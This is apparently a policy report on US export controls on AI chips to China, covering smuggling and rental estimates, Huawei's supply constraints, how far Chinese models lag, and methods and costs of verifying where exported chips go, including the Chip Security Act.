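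All of this assumes that people do the research. Barnett warns that limits on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could automate their work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that much algorithmic progress comes from standard research and engineering, which AI may automate relatively early, and that developers can use a better algorithm in their next training run. Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing power to slow automated research, because the value of the best improvements may only become clear in large training runs. A country with few chips could then run fewer AI systems as researchers and test fewer of their ideas, but it could still acquire research skill by copying a model's weights instead of persuading engineers to move.

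## Have these routes closed China's gap in computing power and models?

Smuggling and renting have roughly doubled the computing power that Chinese companies can use, but the United States still has about five times as much. The gap in models is much smaller, at a few months.

### Five times the chips

ChinaTalk estimated China's computing power from all sources, including smuggling. The table gives its results in H100-equivalents, with a rough American total for comparison.

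| Source | Period | Central estimate | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 2020 to 2025 | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | Mostly 2024 and 2025 | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | Spring 2026 | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| **All Chinese access** | | **2.8 million** | **1.8 to 4.8 million** |
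| Chips in the United States | Since 2022 | About 14 million | Not given |

The American figure combines two estimates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. ChinaTalk uses a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, and 72 per cent of that is about 14 million.

China has about a fifth as much computing power as the United States, counting the chips it smuggles and rents. Without those chips, it would have had about a tenth, or about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. The comparison slightly understates China's share because the American total includes chips that Chinese companies rent in American data centres.

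The Chinese total doesn't depend much on whose estimates one uses. Replacing ChinaTalk's figures with Epoch AI's 660,000 for smuggling and King's 670,000 for renting gives 2.7 million. ChinaTalk's separate estimate, based on how much computing Chinese developers need to train and run their models, also came to about 2.8 million. Even so, ChinaTalk is confident of the total only to within an order of magnitude.

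Counting China's chips in H100-equivalents understates what some of them can do. Chinese companies legally bought about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because they calculate slowly. But the H20 has fast memory, and according to ChinaTalk it may be better than an H100 at running trained models.

A stock of chips also loses its value quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a country that stopped buying would soon have a much smaller share of the world's computing power. China's legal imports are unlikely to grow soon. Nvidia announced on 17 November 2026 that it was halting sales to China, and Beijing has been blocking imports of the company's chips, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that summarises reporting by The Information and The New York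 Times.

The difference is even larger between individual data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the size of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. The site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and is probably one of the largest in China. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power, which is more than all the Chinese-made chips in the table combined.

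### A Chinese chip with foreign parts

Huawei designed about three-quarters of the Chinese-made computing power in the table, but much of the hardware inside its chips came from abroad. An AI chip needs logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, and usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that supply the dies with data. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, found dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026).

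US rules barred TSMC from making these dies for Huawei, so Huawei allegedly ordered them through Sophgo, another Chinese company. Epoch AI values the wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut dies, at about $500 million. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites an estimate that TSMC made more than 2 million dies for companies acting for Huawei. Each 910C uses two dies, so these would be enough for about a million chips, before any production losses. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities and says it followed the rules.

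Huawei still needed memory for those dies. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, just before American controls on it took effect. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of them. Each stack holds 16 gigabytes, a 910C needs 128, and about a fifth of the memory is lost to faults in packaging, so the stockpile could supply:

13 million × 0.8 × 16 × 0.8 ÷ 128 ≈ 1.04 million chips

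BIS had tried to avoid this kind of stockpiling in 2022. The stockpile equalled more than a year of production, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

The shortage has already changed what Huawei makes. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026:

| Memory in the chip | Chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that Chinese factories can make | 750,000 |
| The rest of the stockpile, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
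| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Half of these chips therefore have no HBM. Huawei designed them for reading users' prompts, which depends less on fast memory than writing the answers does. Only about one chip in six has HBM made in China. The smuggling figures are speculative, because Epoch AI inferred them from sudden jumps in two distributors' revenue.

CXMT, the main Chinese maker of HBM, is expanding quickly. Epoch AI's forecast uses industry estimates that CXMT will go from 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028.

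### Tools from the factory next door

Huawei can no longer use TSMC, so it now depends mainly on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC for dies. SMIC needs hundreds of specialised machines, many of them American, Dutch or Japanese.

*Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) described how Chinese companies allegedly got such machines despite the controls. Two SMIC factories stood side by side, joined by an overhead track that could carry wafers between them. One was on the US Entity List, but the other could import advanced tools on the claim that it made only older kinds of chip. Patel and colleagues found the same arrangement at factories linked to Huawei, where an unlisted start-up was building across the street from a listed chipmaker. They estimated that Huawei's network of factories would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, more than half of it at American companies.

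Pakistan's buyers had used front companies in much the same way. The method worked well for most tools but not for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the controls on them apply to the whole of China, so a neighbouring company that isn't on an export-control list can't buy one either.

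SMIC compensates for its older lithography machines by printing a layer in several passes, which is slower and wastes more chips. Blablová and Rahman reported in July 2025 that fewer than half of SMIC's most advanced chips worked, compared with about 90 per cent at TSMC for the same generation. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million.

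Chipmaking machines also wear out, so a factory that owns them still depends on the companies that made them. Patel and colleagues thought that if the United States cut off all equipment and servicing with any American content, existing Chinese factories would be severely handicapped, or even unable to operate, within six months. A smuggled AI server, by contrast, can run for years without Nvidia's help.

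China has also tried to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype with the help of former ASML engineers. Its builders used second-hand parts from older ASML machines and components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. The prototype produced extreme-ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip, mainly because it lacked optics as precise as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Nine months later, Epoch AI still expected Chinese EUV machines to arrive only after 2030.

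The prototype lacks the optics it needs, much as Libya's centrifuge programme had thousands of casings but no rotors. China has far better engineers than Libya had and may well make the optics eventually, but it can't get them by finding another reseller.

### Why more memory won't be enough

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and that Nvidia's 5.9 million chips will have the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's total would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

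If Huawei could use only Chinese-made HBM, the gap would be much wider. Epoch AI breaks it into two parts:

gap = (Nvidia's usable memory ÷ Huawei's) × (Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte ÷ Huawei's)

For 2026 that is 73 × 2.7, or nearly 200. For 2028 it is 11 × 9, or about 100. CXMT's expansion makes memory much less scarce, but Nvidia's chips improve so fast that the overall gap only halves. Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, around 1 per cent of Nvidia's output.

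Smuggling wouldn't narrow the gap much. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied it in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would still produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. These forecasts rest on outside estimates of factory capacity and on both companies' published plans. With Chinese-made HBM alone, the gap is smaller when output is measured by memory speed, which matters more for some work. Measured that way, Huawei's output would be about 3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028.

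Huawei's other option is to redesign its products. It plans to stack two layers of logic so that older transistors fit into less space. American controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding the layers. But the first Ascend chip to use the method is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack layers with denser transistors. Huawei also links far more chips into one system than Nvidia does, up to 8,192 in a product planned for late 2026. This partly makes up for each chip's weakness, but it uses more power and needs more complicated software.

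Software has already been a problem for Huawei's Ascend chips, which are a decent substitute for Nvidia's for running models but have been a poor one for training them. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also attributes a delay in DeepSeek's next model to the use of Huawei's chips.

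### Three months behind, or seven

Despite the large gap in chips, the best Chinese open-weight model was only months behind closed models in late 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag by finding the first public closed model to score as high as each open-weight model on an index of many tests. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model.

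Other measures give longer lags. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, an older comparison across 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can prepare for public ones, deliberately or not.

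The cybersecurity lag may soon be hard to interpret. Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before publishing the weights (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A low score could reflect the developer's caution rather than a lack of skill, and anyone with the weights may be able to restore some of the ability through further training.

All these figures compare released models. American laboratories have stronger models they haven't released, and Chinese laboratories may too, so nobody outside the laboratories knows the lag between the best models on each side.

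The lag also reflects more than access to chips. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, about twice as far behind as Kimi. Yet Amazon is one of the five companies that own 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and export controls don't stop it from buying more.

### How a short lag fits with a large gap

Catching up takes less computing power than leading. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a laboratory with 1/k as much as the leader reaches the same level after:

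t = log k ÷ log r years

With a fifth of the computing power (k = 5) and Epoch AI's central estimate of r = 10, the lag is a little over eight months. With the highest estimate, r = 60, it is less than five months. Both are longer than Raschka's three months. At r = 10, a three-month lag would mean that Moonshot had more than half the leader's computing power for training.

Moonshot may have come closer to that than the national totals suggest, because no country spends all its computing power on one model. Training a model like xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, takes about three months on 160,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, or about 6 per cent of the computing power available to China. Distillation also reduces the computing power a follower needs, and Kimi K3.1 Pro didn't need a new base model. According to Maier, it differs from Kimi K3 mainly in the training after pre-training.

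Renting chips also helped. According to reporting that Parekh summarises, Moonshot accessed the vast majority of its Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and those chips were vital in training Kimi K3. This is the clearest known case of a supply route around the chip controls producing a model near the frontier.

The gap may get harder to close. If training runs have doubled in size every six months since Grok 4, a frontier run now takes more than a million H100s for three months. That is about 40 per cent of the Chinese total in the table, and dozens of companies share that total.

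Besides training a model, a developer needs computing power to run it for customers, test ideas for the next one, and generate the practice problems and answers that reinforcement learning uses. If the best Chinese and American models were equally good and each copy needed 16 H100s, the chips in the United States could run about 900,000 copies at once, and the chips available to China about 175,000. The country with more copies would get more software written or research done each week.

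Chinese companies appear to be short of computing power for this kind of use. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported that Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because demand at home exceeded supply. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Lower prices and poorer customers must explain part of that difference.

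Total computing power hardly matters, though, to an army that only wants to run a good open model on a few hundred chips. The controls have delayed that use by a few months.

### Did the controls fail?

The case that these routes closed the gap starts with the models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the lag of the best open-weight models at nearly ten months in December 2024 and at two to three and a half months by mid-2026. Chinese developers closed most of that distance while the controls were in force. In October 2026, Moonshot charged half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). The lower price suggests that Moonshot wasn't desperate for chips, unless it was selling at a loss.

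Critics also argue that the controls created a competitor. Huawei's chairman, Xu Zhijun, has said that American restrictions unintentionally strengthened China's chip industry, according to *Huawei chairman says US sanctions unintentionally triggered China’s massive semiconductor supply chain* (2026). Huawei expected its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports. Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls, and Jensen Huang put its share at 50 per cent in May 2025. Both companies have an interest in the argument, but it is plausible, because a Chinese developer that can't count on Nvidia has a reason to put up with Huawei's software and help fix it.

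Supporters of the controls can reply that China would have built up its own chipmaking anyway. Its 2017 AI plan listed hardware as a weakness. Patel and colleagues point to solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, where Chinese companies copied foreign technology and took over the market without comparable controls to spur them. They describe Chinese factories installing a domestic tool beside a foreign one and running the same experiments on both, so selling China more equipment could also speed up its chipmaking.

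The best evidence that the controls matter is how little computing power Chinese companies get for the money they could spend. Alibaba's capital spending was $7.6 billion between July and September 2026, according to Chan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. If it had spent half of that on Nvidia's B300s at about $40,000 each, it could have bought 95,000 chips, equivalent to nearly 240,000 H100s. Huawei's factories and suppliers together produce the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s a quarter. China also has plenty of electricity, so power isn't the obstacle. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues on similar grounds that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay.

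That sum slightly overstates the effect of the controls. Nvidia's output is limited, so Alibaba would have had to outbid American buyers for the chips, and SMIC would have trailed TSMC even without the controls. But Huawei's dependence on foreign dies and memory strongly suggests that China would have more chips in an open market. The controls have kept China's computing power well below what its companies would have bought, but have done much less to hold back its best models.

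Export controls could reduce China's computing power for several years in the 2020s but leave it with a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) cites experts who expect the latest restrictions to reduce access to chips in the short term and add to Beijing's incentive to make its own.

### What would settle the argument

Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory will be gone in 2027. If its production falls that year, much of its recent growth came from imported parts. If Huawei is making ten million H100-equivalents a year from Chinese parts by 2028, instead of the one million that Epoch AI forecasts, the case that the controls backfired becomes much stronger. But fast growth alone wouldn't prove that the controls caused it. To show that, one would have to compare chipmaking with Chinese industries that had similar subsidies and no foreign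 controls.

The November 2026 rule on renting provides a test of how much Chinese models depend on access to American chips. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back* that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. Parekh reports that Moonshot has already dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. If renting and smuggling are much reduced and Chinese models are still only three months behind at the end of 2027, access to American chips mattered less than supporters of the controls believe.

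A longer lag would be harder to interpret, because American companies also began blocking distillation much more aggressively in September 2026. Researchers at DeepSeek estimated in October that the lag could grow to nine months if distillation became impossible, even before the new rule on renting. One could separate the two causes by their effects. A shortage of chips should lead to fewer new base models, higher rental prices in China and limits on how much customers can use. Without distillation, Chinese developers could still train large models, but these would probably be weaker at skills such as coding, which developers had used American models' answers to teach.

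Chinese companies' purchases would be the most direct evidence of whether Huawei has become a real substitute for Nvidia. If they could buy Nvidia's best chips freely and still chose Huawei's Ascend chips for training, the controls would have lost most of their purpose. Epoch AI finds that they still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them. But they can't choose freely at present, because Washington restricts sales of the best chips and Beijing discourages companies from buying the rest.

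## What would make controls hold against many suppliers, and at what cost?

Once a chip has left the seller, BIS usually knows only what the buyer has declared about it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten methods that could be started within about a year to check such declarations. Six check where the chips are, two check who has them, and two check what people use them for.

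Avellar and Grunewald rate a method "high" if state-linked buyers, companies using shell firms, and brokers set up to supply forbidden customers would find it hard to evade. A sophisticated evader could get around a "medium" method, and a moderately well-resourced one could defeat a "low" method alone. The ratings are their judgement and don't come from tests. The last column of the table is a separate judgement, based on how the cost grows when thousands of small firms own the chips.

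| Method | Checks | Rating | Practical for many small owners? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Location | Low | Partly |
| On-site inspections | Location | High | No |
| Fixed cameras | Location | Medium | No |
| Video tours directed by an auditor | Location | Medium | Partly |
| Random requests to return chips | Location | High | Partly |
| Timing chips' replies to a server | Location | High | Yes |
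| Enhanced customer checks | Owner | Medium | Partly |
| Audits of those checks | Owner | Medium | Partly |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Use | Low | Partly |
| Audits of cloud providers | Use | Medium | Only if providers share data |

### Timing a reply

Advanced AI chips hold a secret cryptographic key that they can use to prove their identity. In a delay-based location check, a trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its answer with the key, and the server times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, according to *AI Compute Governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip's distance d in kilometres is at most:

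d ≤ 200 × t ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds places the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The chip may be much closer, because real networks are slower than an unbroken fibre.

Suppose BIS wants to know whether Meranti Cloud's chips are still in Kuala Lumpur. A test server in the city can send a chip a message and time the reply. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. If the reply arrives in 10, the chip isn't in Shenzhen. A slow reply doesn't show where the chip is, since the network may be congested, so the server should repeat the test and keep the fastest time. For places near China, the test server must be very close to the data centre. Hanoi is only about 130 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a test server there could rule out a site across the border only if the reply came within 1.3 milliseconds.

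Combining several landmarks gives a better estimate. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the precision at roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the method. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median of about 60 miles (100 kilometres), which is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres. GPS is more precise, but its signals may not reach chips inside a data centre, and IAPS says about $200 of equipment can fake them.

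An owner can delay a chip's reply to make it look further away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. A system that relies on typical internet speeds is easier to fool, because a private fibre line is faster than usual. Tee and Happel also warn, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key, in which case a computer in Kuala Lumpur could answer for a chip in Shenzhen. They propose recognising each chip by small quirks of its hardware instead, which was up to 100 per cent accurate in small-scale tests. IAPS accepts that even moderately advanced adversaries could manipulate delay-based checks. The "high" rating therefore seems fair for a broker with a rented office but too high for a state-backed buyer.

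The checks also work only when a chip is running and connected, so they can't find one in a warehouse or a shipping container. A smuggler can keep the chips from contacting the landmarks. BIS would then learn only which chips had stopped responding, though that would help investigators decide whom to visit. Timing also can't show who is using a chip, so the checks wouldn't reveal a Chinese company renting chips that are where they should be.

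Location verification is still the cheapest method for a trade spread across many firms, because its cost hardly depends on how many of them own the chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that new firmware, the software built into the chip, would cost under $1 million. The landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which matches the estimate in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. For comparison, $12.5 million would buy about 310 of Nvidia's B300 chips at $40,000 each.

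On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits. It already covers more than 100,000 chips, less than 2 per cent of the number Epoch AI expected Nvidia to make in 2026 alone. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no starting date and didn't explain what would happen to companies that refused. The software also relies on signed reports that work only on Blackwell and newer chips, which leaves out the H100.

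### Visits and returned chips

A good inspection can find a chip that is switched off, but the dummy servers in the Supermicro case show that inspectors can't rely on stickers. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check that machines work and, where possible, use a running chip's key to confirm its identity. Inspectors should also verify the identity of the people they meet, since prosecutors allege that one defendant in the Supermicro case posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm.

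Inspectors also need to know what they should find. BIS has records of what sellers shipped, but it doesn't generally require buyers to keep an inventory of what they still hold. It does require this of data centres it has approved in advance under its "validated end user" programme, which must also report twice a year.

An inspection costs about the same whether the owner has one server or a thousand. If it costs $10,000, that is 3 per cent of the price of one server with eight B300s, but 0.003 per cent of the price of a thousand such servers. Inspections therefore suit large importers. Lower thresholds, such as the memory limits proposed for unregistered clusters, would add many small sites to inspect.

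Video is cheaper, but an owner could fake the feed with AI. An auditor can make that harder by asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Fixed cameras can film continuously, but somebody has to install them at every site, which makes them a poor choice for small owners.

Under a system of random returns, BIS would pick serial numbers from a central registry and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff would check the chips and send them back. If a share s of an owner's chips has gone missing, the chance that k random requests include at least one missing chip is approximately:

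P = 1 − (1 − s)^k

If Meranti has sold half its chips, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of five requests will be for a missing chip. If it has sold only 5 per cent, the chance falls to 23 per cent, and BIS would need to make 59 requests to raise it to 95 per cent.

The number of requests needed depends much more on the number of owners than on the number of chips. At five requests per owner, 100,000 chips would require 50 requests if ten large companies owned them and 5,000 if a thousand small ones did. Avellar and Grunewald argue that the disruption would be slight because data centres already replace about nine chips in every 2,000 each year. That is true for a large owner, but five requests a year would roughly double the number of replacements at Meranti, which has 1,024 chips.

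The deadline also leaves a gap, because a courier could fly one chip from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in an afternoon. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest making owners use an established shipping company that records where it collected the parcel. An owner might also put the right serial number on the wrong chip, so embassy staff would need training to spot this.

### Who owns the buyer, and who pays if it resells?

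Sellers already collect a customer's name, address and declared affiliations. In high-risk cases, Avellar and Grunewald would also require them to identify the customer's real owners, directors and major shareholders and search company records for links to restricted firms. Software can do much of this, which keeps the cost down when there are many customers. It can miss a well-hidden owner if its data are incomplete, and it screens buyers only before the sale, so it won't catch a buyer that starts smuggling later.

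Independent audits would test whether sellers had made these checks. A seller might avoid them by not reporting a large customer, so BIS would compare the reports with shipping records. If all sellers used the same reporting system, BIS could also add up each buyer's purchases and notice a buyer ordering small amounts from dozens of resellers, a pattern no single reseller can see.

Tracing documents has a lower rating because smugglers can forge the documents and because following every chip through several countries would be impractical. Nvidia sells through a few large distributors, such as TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, which supply many more small resellers.

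Avellar and Grunewald explain that under current law, Nvidia and the server makers aren't responsible for what happens after a resale unless they knew of a plan to divert the chips or ignored signs of one. Foreign resellers are also liable, but the United States may have trouble collecting a fine or arresting anyone without help from the country where they live.

A fine also has to be large enough to make up for the chance that the seller isn't caught. If a seller makes $1 million on a diverted order and has a one in four chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $4 million before the sale loses money on average. A shell company with no assets can ignore such a fine but a large distributor can't, so making distributors liable for resellers they choose carelessly would put pressure on hundreds of small firms through a few large ones. This would also hurt some honest newcomers, because a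 cautious distributor would find it safer to drop them than to investigate them.

### What are the chips doing?

A seller can compare a customer's declared use with its line of business. A small biology laboratory that orders thousands of chips should attract questions. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check "low", because a smuggler can set up or buy a company with a plausible need for computing power.

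Cloud providers have better evidence because they record what each customer uses for billing. An auditor can calculate the total as:

operations = peak speed × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Each of the hypothetical laboratory's 66 contracts is for 758 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed for 90 days, the chips in one contract perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. All 66 contracts total 1.5 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold for frontier models in the abandoned control on model weights. Each provider's audit would look unremarkable, so only someone who could add up the results would detect the frontier-sized run.

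Avellar and Grunewald therefore want cloud providers to share information, much as American banks do to detect fraud. This is the main way to detect a customer who rents from many small suppliers, but providers would have to reveal commercially sensitive information about their customers and identify the owner behind any shell company. The November 2026 cloud rule limits how much computing power a provider supplies at one time, so audits would need to measure capacity as well as total use.

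Usage patterns can help providers identify AI training. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised it with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as electricity use and network traffic. Researchers haven't systematically tested these classifiers on customers who try to disguise the work, and accuracy falls when a customer splits training between providers. Providers also can't use them to tell what a model is for, and some of the most dangerous uses may need too little computing power to stand out.

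A meter built into the chip would depend less on the provider's honesty. Ansari describes one design that would add 10,000 small security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, to a chip like the H100, taking up less than 1 per cent of its area. But developing such meters could take 18 months to four years, and getting them into enough data centres could take another four years, so they would not help against smuggling in 2027.

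### Four hundred and fifty million dollars

The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone was on course to make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. If BIS spent that whole budget on checking those chips, it would have about $76 per chip, and it also has to control every other dual-use item. Company-1's alleged purchases in the Supermicro case were worth more than five times the requested budget.

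Avellar and Grunewald think that even $450 million would leave BIS short of resources. To avoid a large increase in government staff, they would have private auditors do much of the work, while BIS accredits the auditors and investigates suspicious cases. No such accreditation system exists yet. Private auditors would help with small suppliers because an audit firm in Malaysia, for example, can hire local staff who know the companies and the language. But an auditor whom the seller chooses and pays may be reluctant to find problems, so BIS would have to recheck some audits itself.

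### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill now in Congress, would make some of these checks compulsory. It would require the Commerce Department to make companies either track where their exported AI chips are or keep checking their stocks of them. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

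Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, approved adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, and describes this as the last approval the measures needed. Politico wrote only that Scott had "signaled his support", according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On 4 December the final text was still unpublished and the Act was not yet law. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but in 2025 Nvidia successfully lobbied to remove a different chip measure from it.

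The Chip Security Act's effect on small resellers will depend on which checks it accepts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) included timed replies, site audits and certificates from American companies that keep secure control of their chips among its options. A certificate might be reasonable for a company like Oracle running its own data centre, but a reseller in Johor would need one of the other checks.

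The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia didn't confirm this, but its decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes the industry's objection hard to sustain, at least for newer chips. An earlier version of the bill gave companies 180 days to comply. That may be enough for a firmware update but not for a new chip design, which usually takes two or three years.

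### Would foreign customers still buy?

Foreign customers may not want a chip that reports to an American company or government. Chinese officials have already questioned the security of Nvidia's products, and Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that a government mandate would raise doubts about American technology in general. Hoefer's *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) expects chip tracking to do more harm than good.

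Supporters reply that timing a signal reveals only a rough location and gives nobody access to the data on the chip. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, also reports that the bill says it doesn't require a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That answers the claim about what the Act requires now, but customers may reasonably worry about later requirements. IAPS itself discusses systems that could disable or slow down a chip if its owner can't prove where it is. Hackers could attack any such feature, and a false alarm could shut down a hospital's servers.

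For now, buyers who dislike tracking have few other suppliers to choose from. Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home. Nvidia will be more likely to lose these buyers if Chinese production grows, and a customer planning a data centre for 2030 may already take that into account.

Tracking could also help sales if it let BIS relax broader restrictions. IAPS argues that better evidence about individual chips would reduce the need for licence requirements that cover whole countries. A Malaysian company that could show where its chips were might then get a licence in days instead of months. Foreign governments would have more reason to cooperate if the United States promised easier access to chips in advance, because otherwise they would get only the inspections.

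### Is it cheaper to control the factory?

A few companies design and make nearly all advanced chips, so applying controls at the factory seems less wasteful than chasing thousands of resellers after the chips are sold. Nvidia can record a chip's serial number and install its key before the chip leaves the factory, at very little cost. Every later check depends on such records, and resellers can't refuse to take part in a step that is finished before they receive the chip.

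A factory can't tell which customers will smuggle its chips. If the only tool is to sell less to a risky country, honest buyers will lose most of the chips withheld. Suppose smugglers divert a tenth of the chips sent to a country. If a cut of 1,000 chips fell evenly, smugglers would lose 100 and legitimate customers 900. Smugglers would probably lose even fewer, because they can pay more. Once tracking is in place, it can cost far less than those lost sales.

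The comparison has a different result for chipmaking equipment, because the buyer is usually the final user, the machines are few and very large, and their makers have to keep servicing them. The MATCH Act, one of the other two bills that Scott approved, would tighten controls on sales and servicing of this equipment. The third bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Nvidia has already told investors to expect no revenue from China, so the ban would cost it little additional revenue unless Beijing and Washington would otherwise have let sales resume.

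The MATCH Act would put more of the cost on allies. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron would face restrictions too. The bill would give partner governments 150 days to align their own controls with American ones. Negotiators have already softened it to let ASML service restricted machines in China with American permission, instead of banning that work outright.
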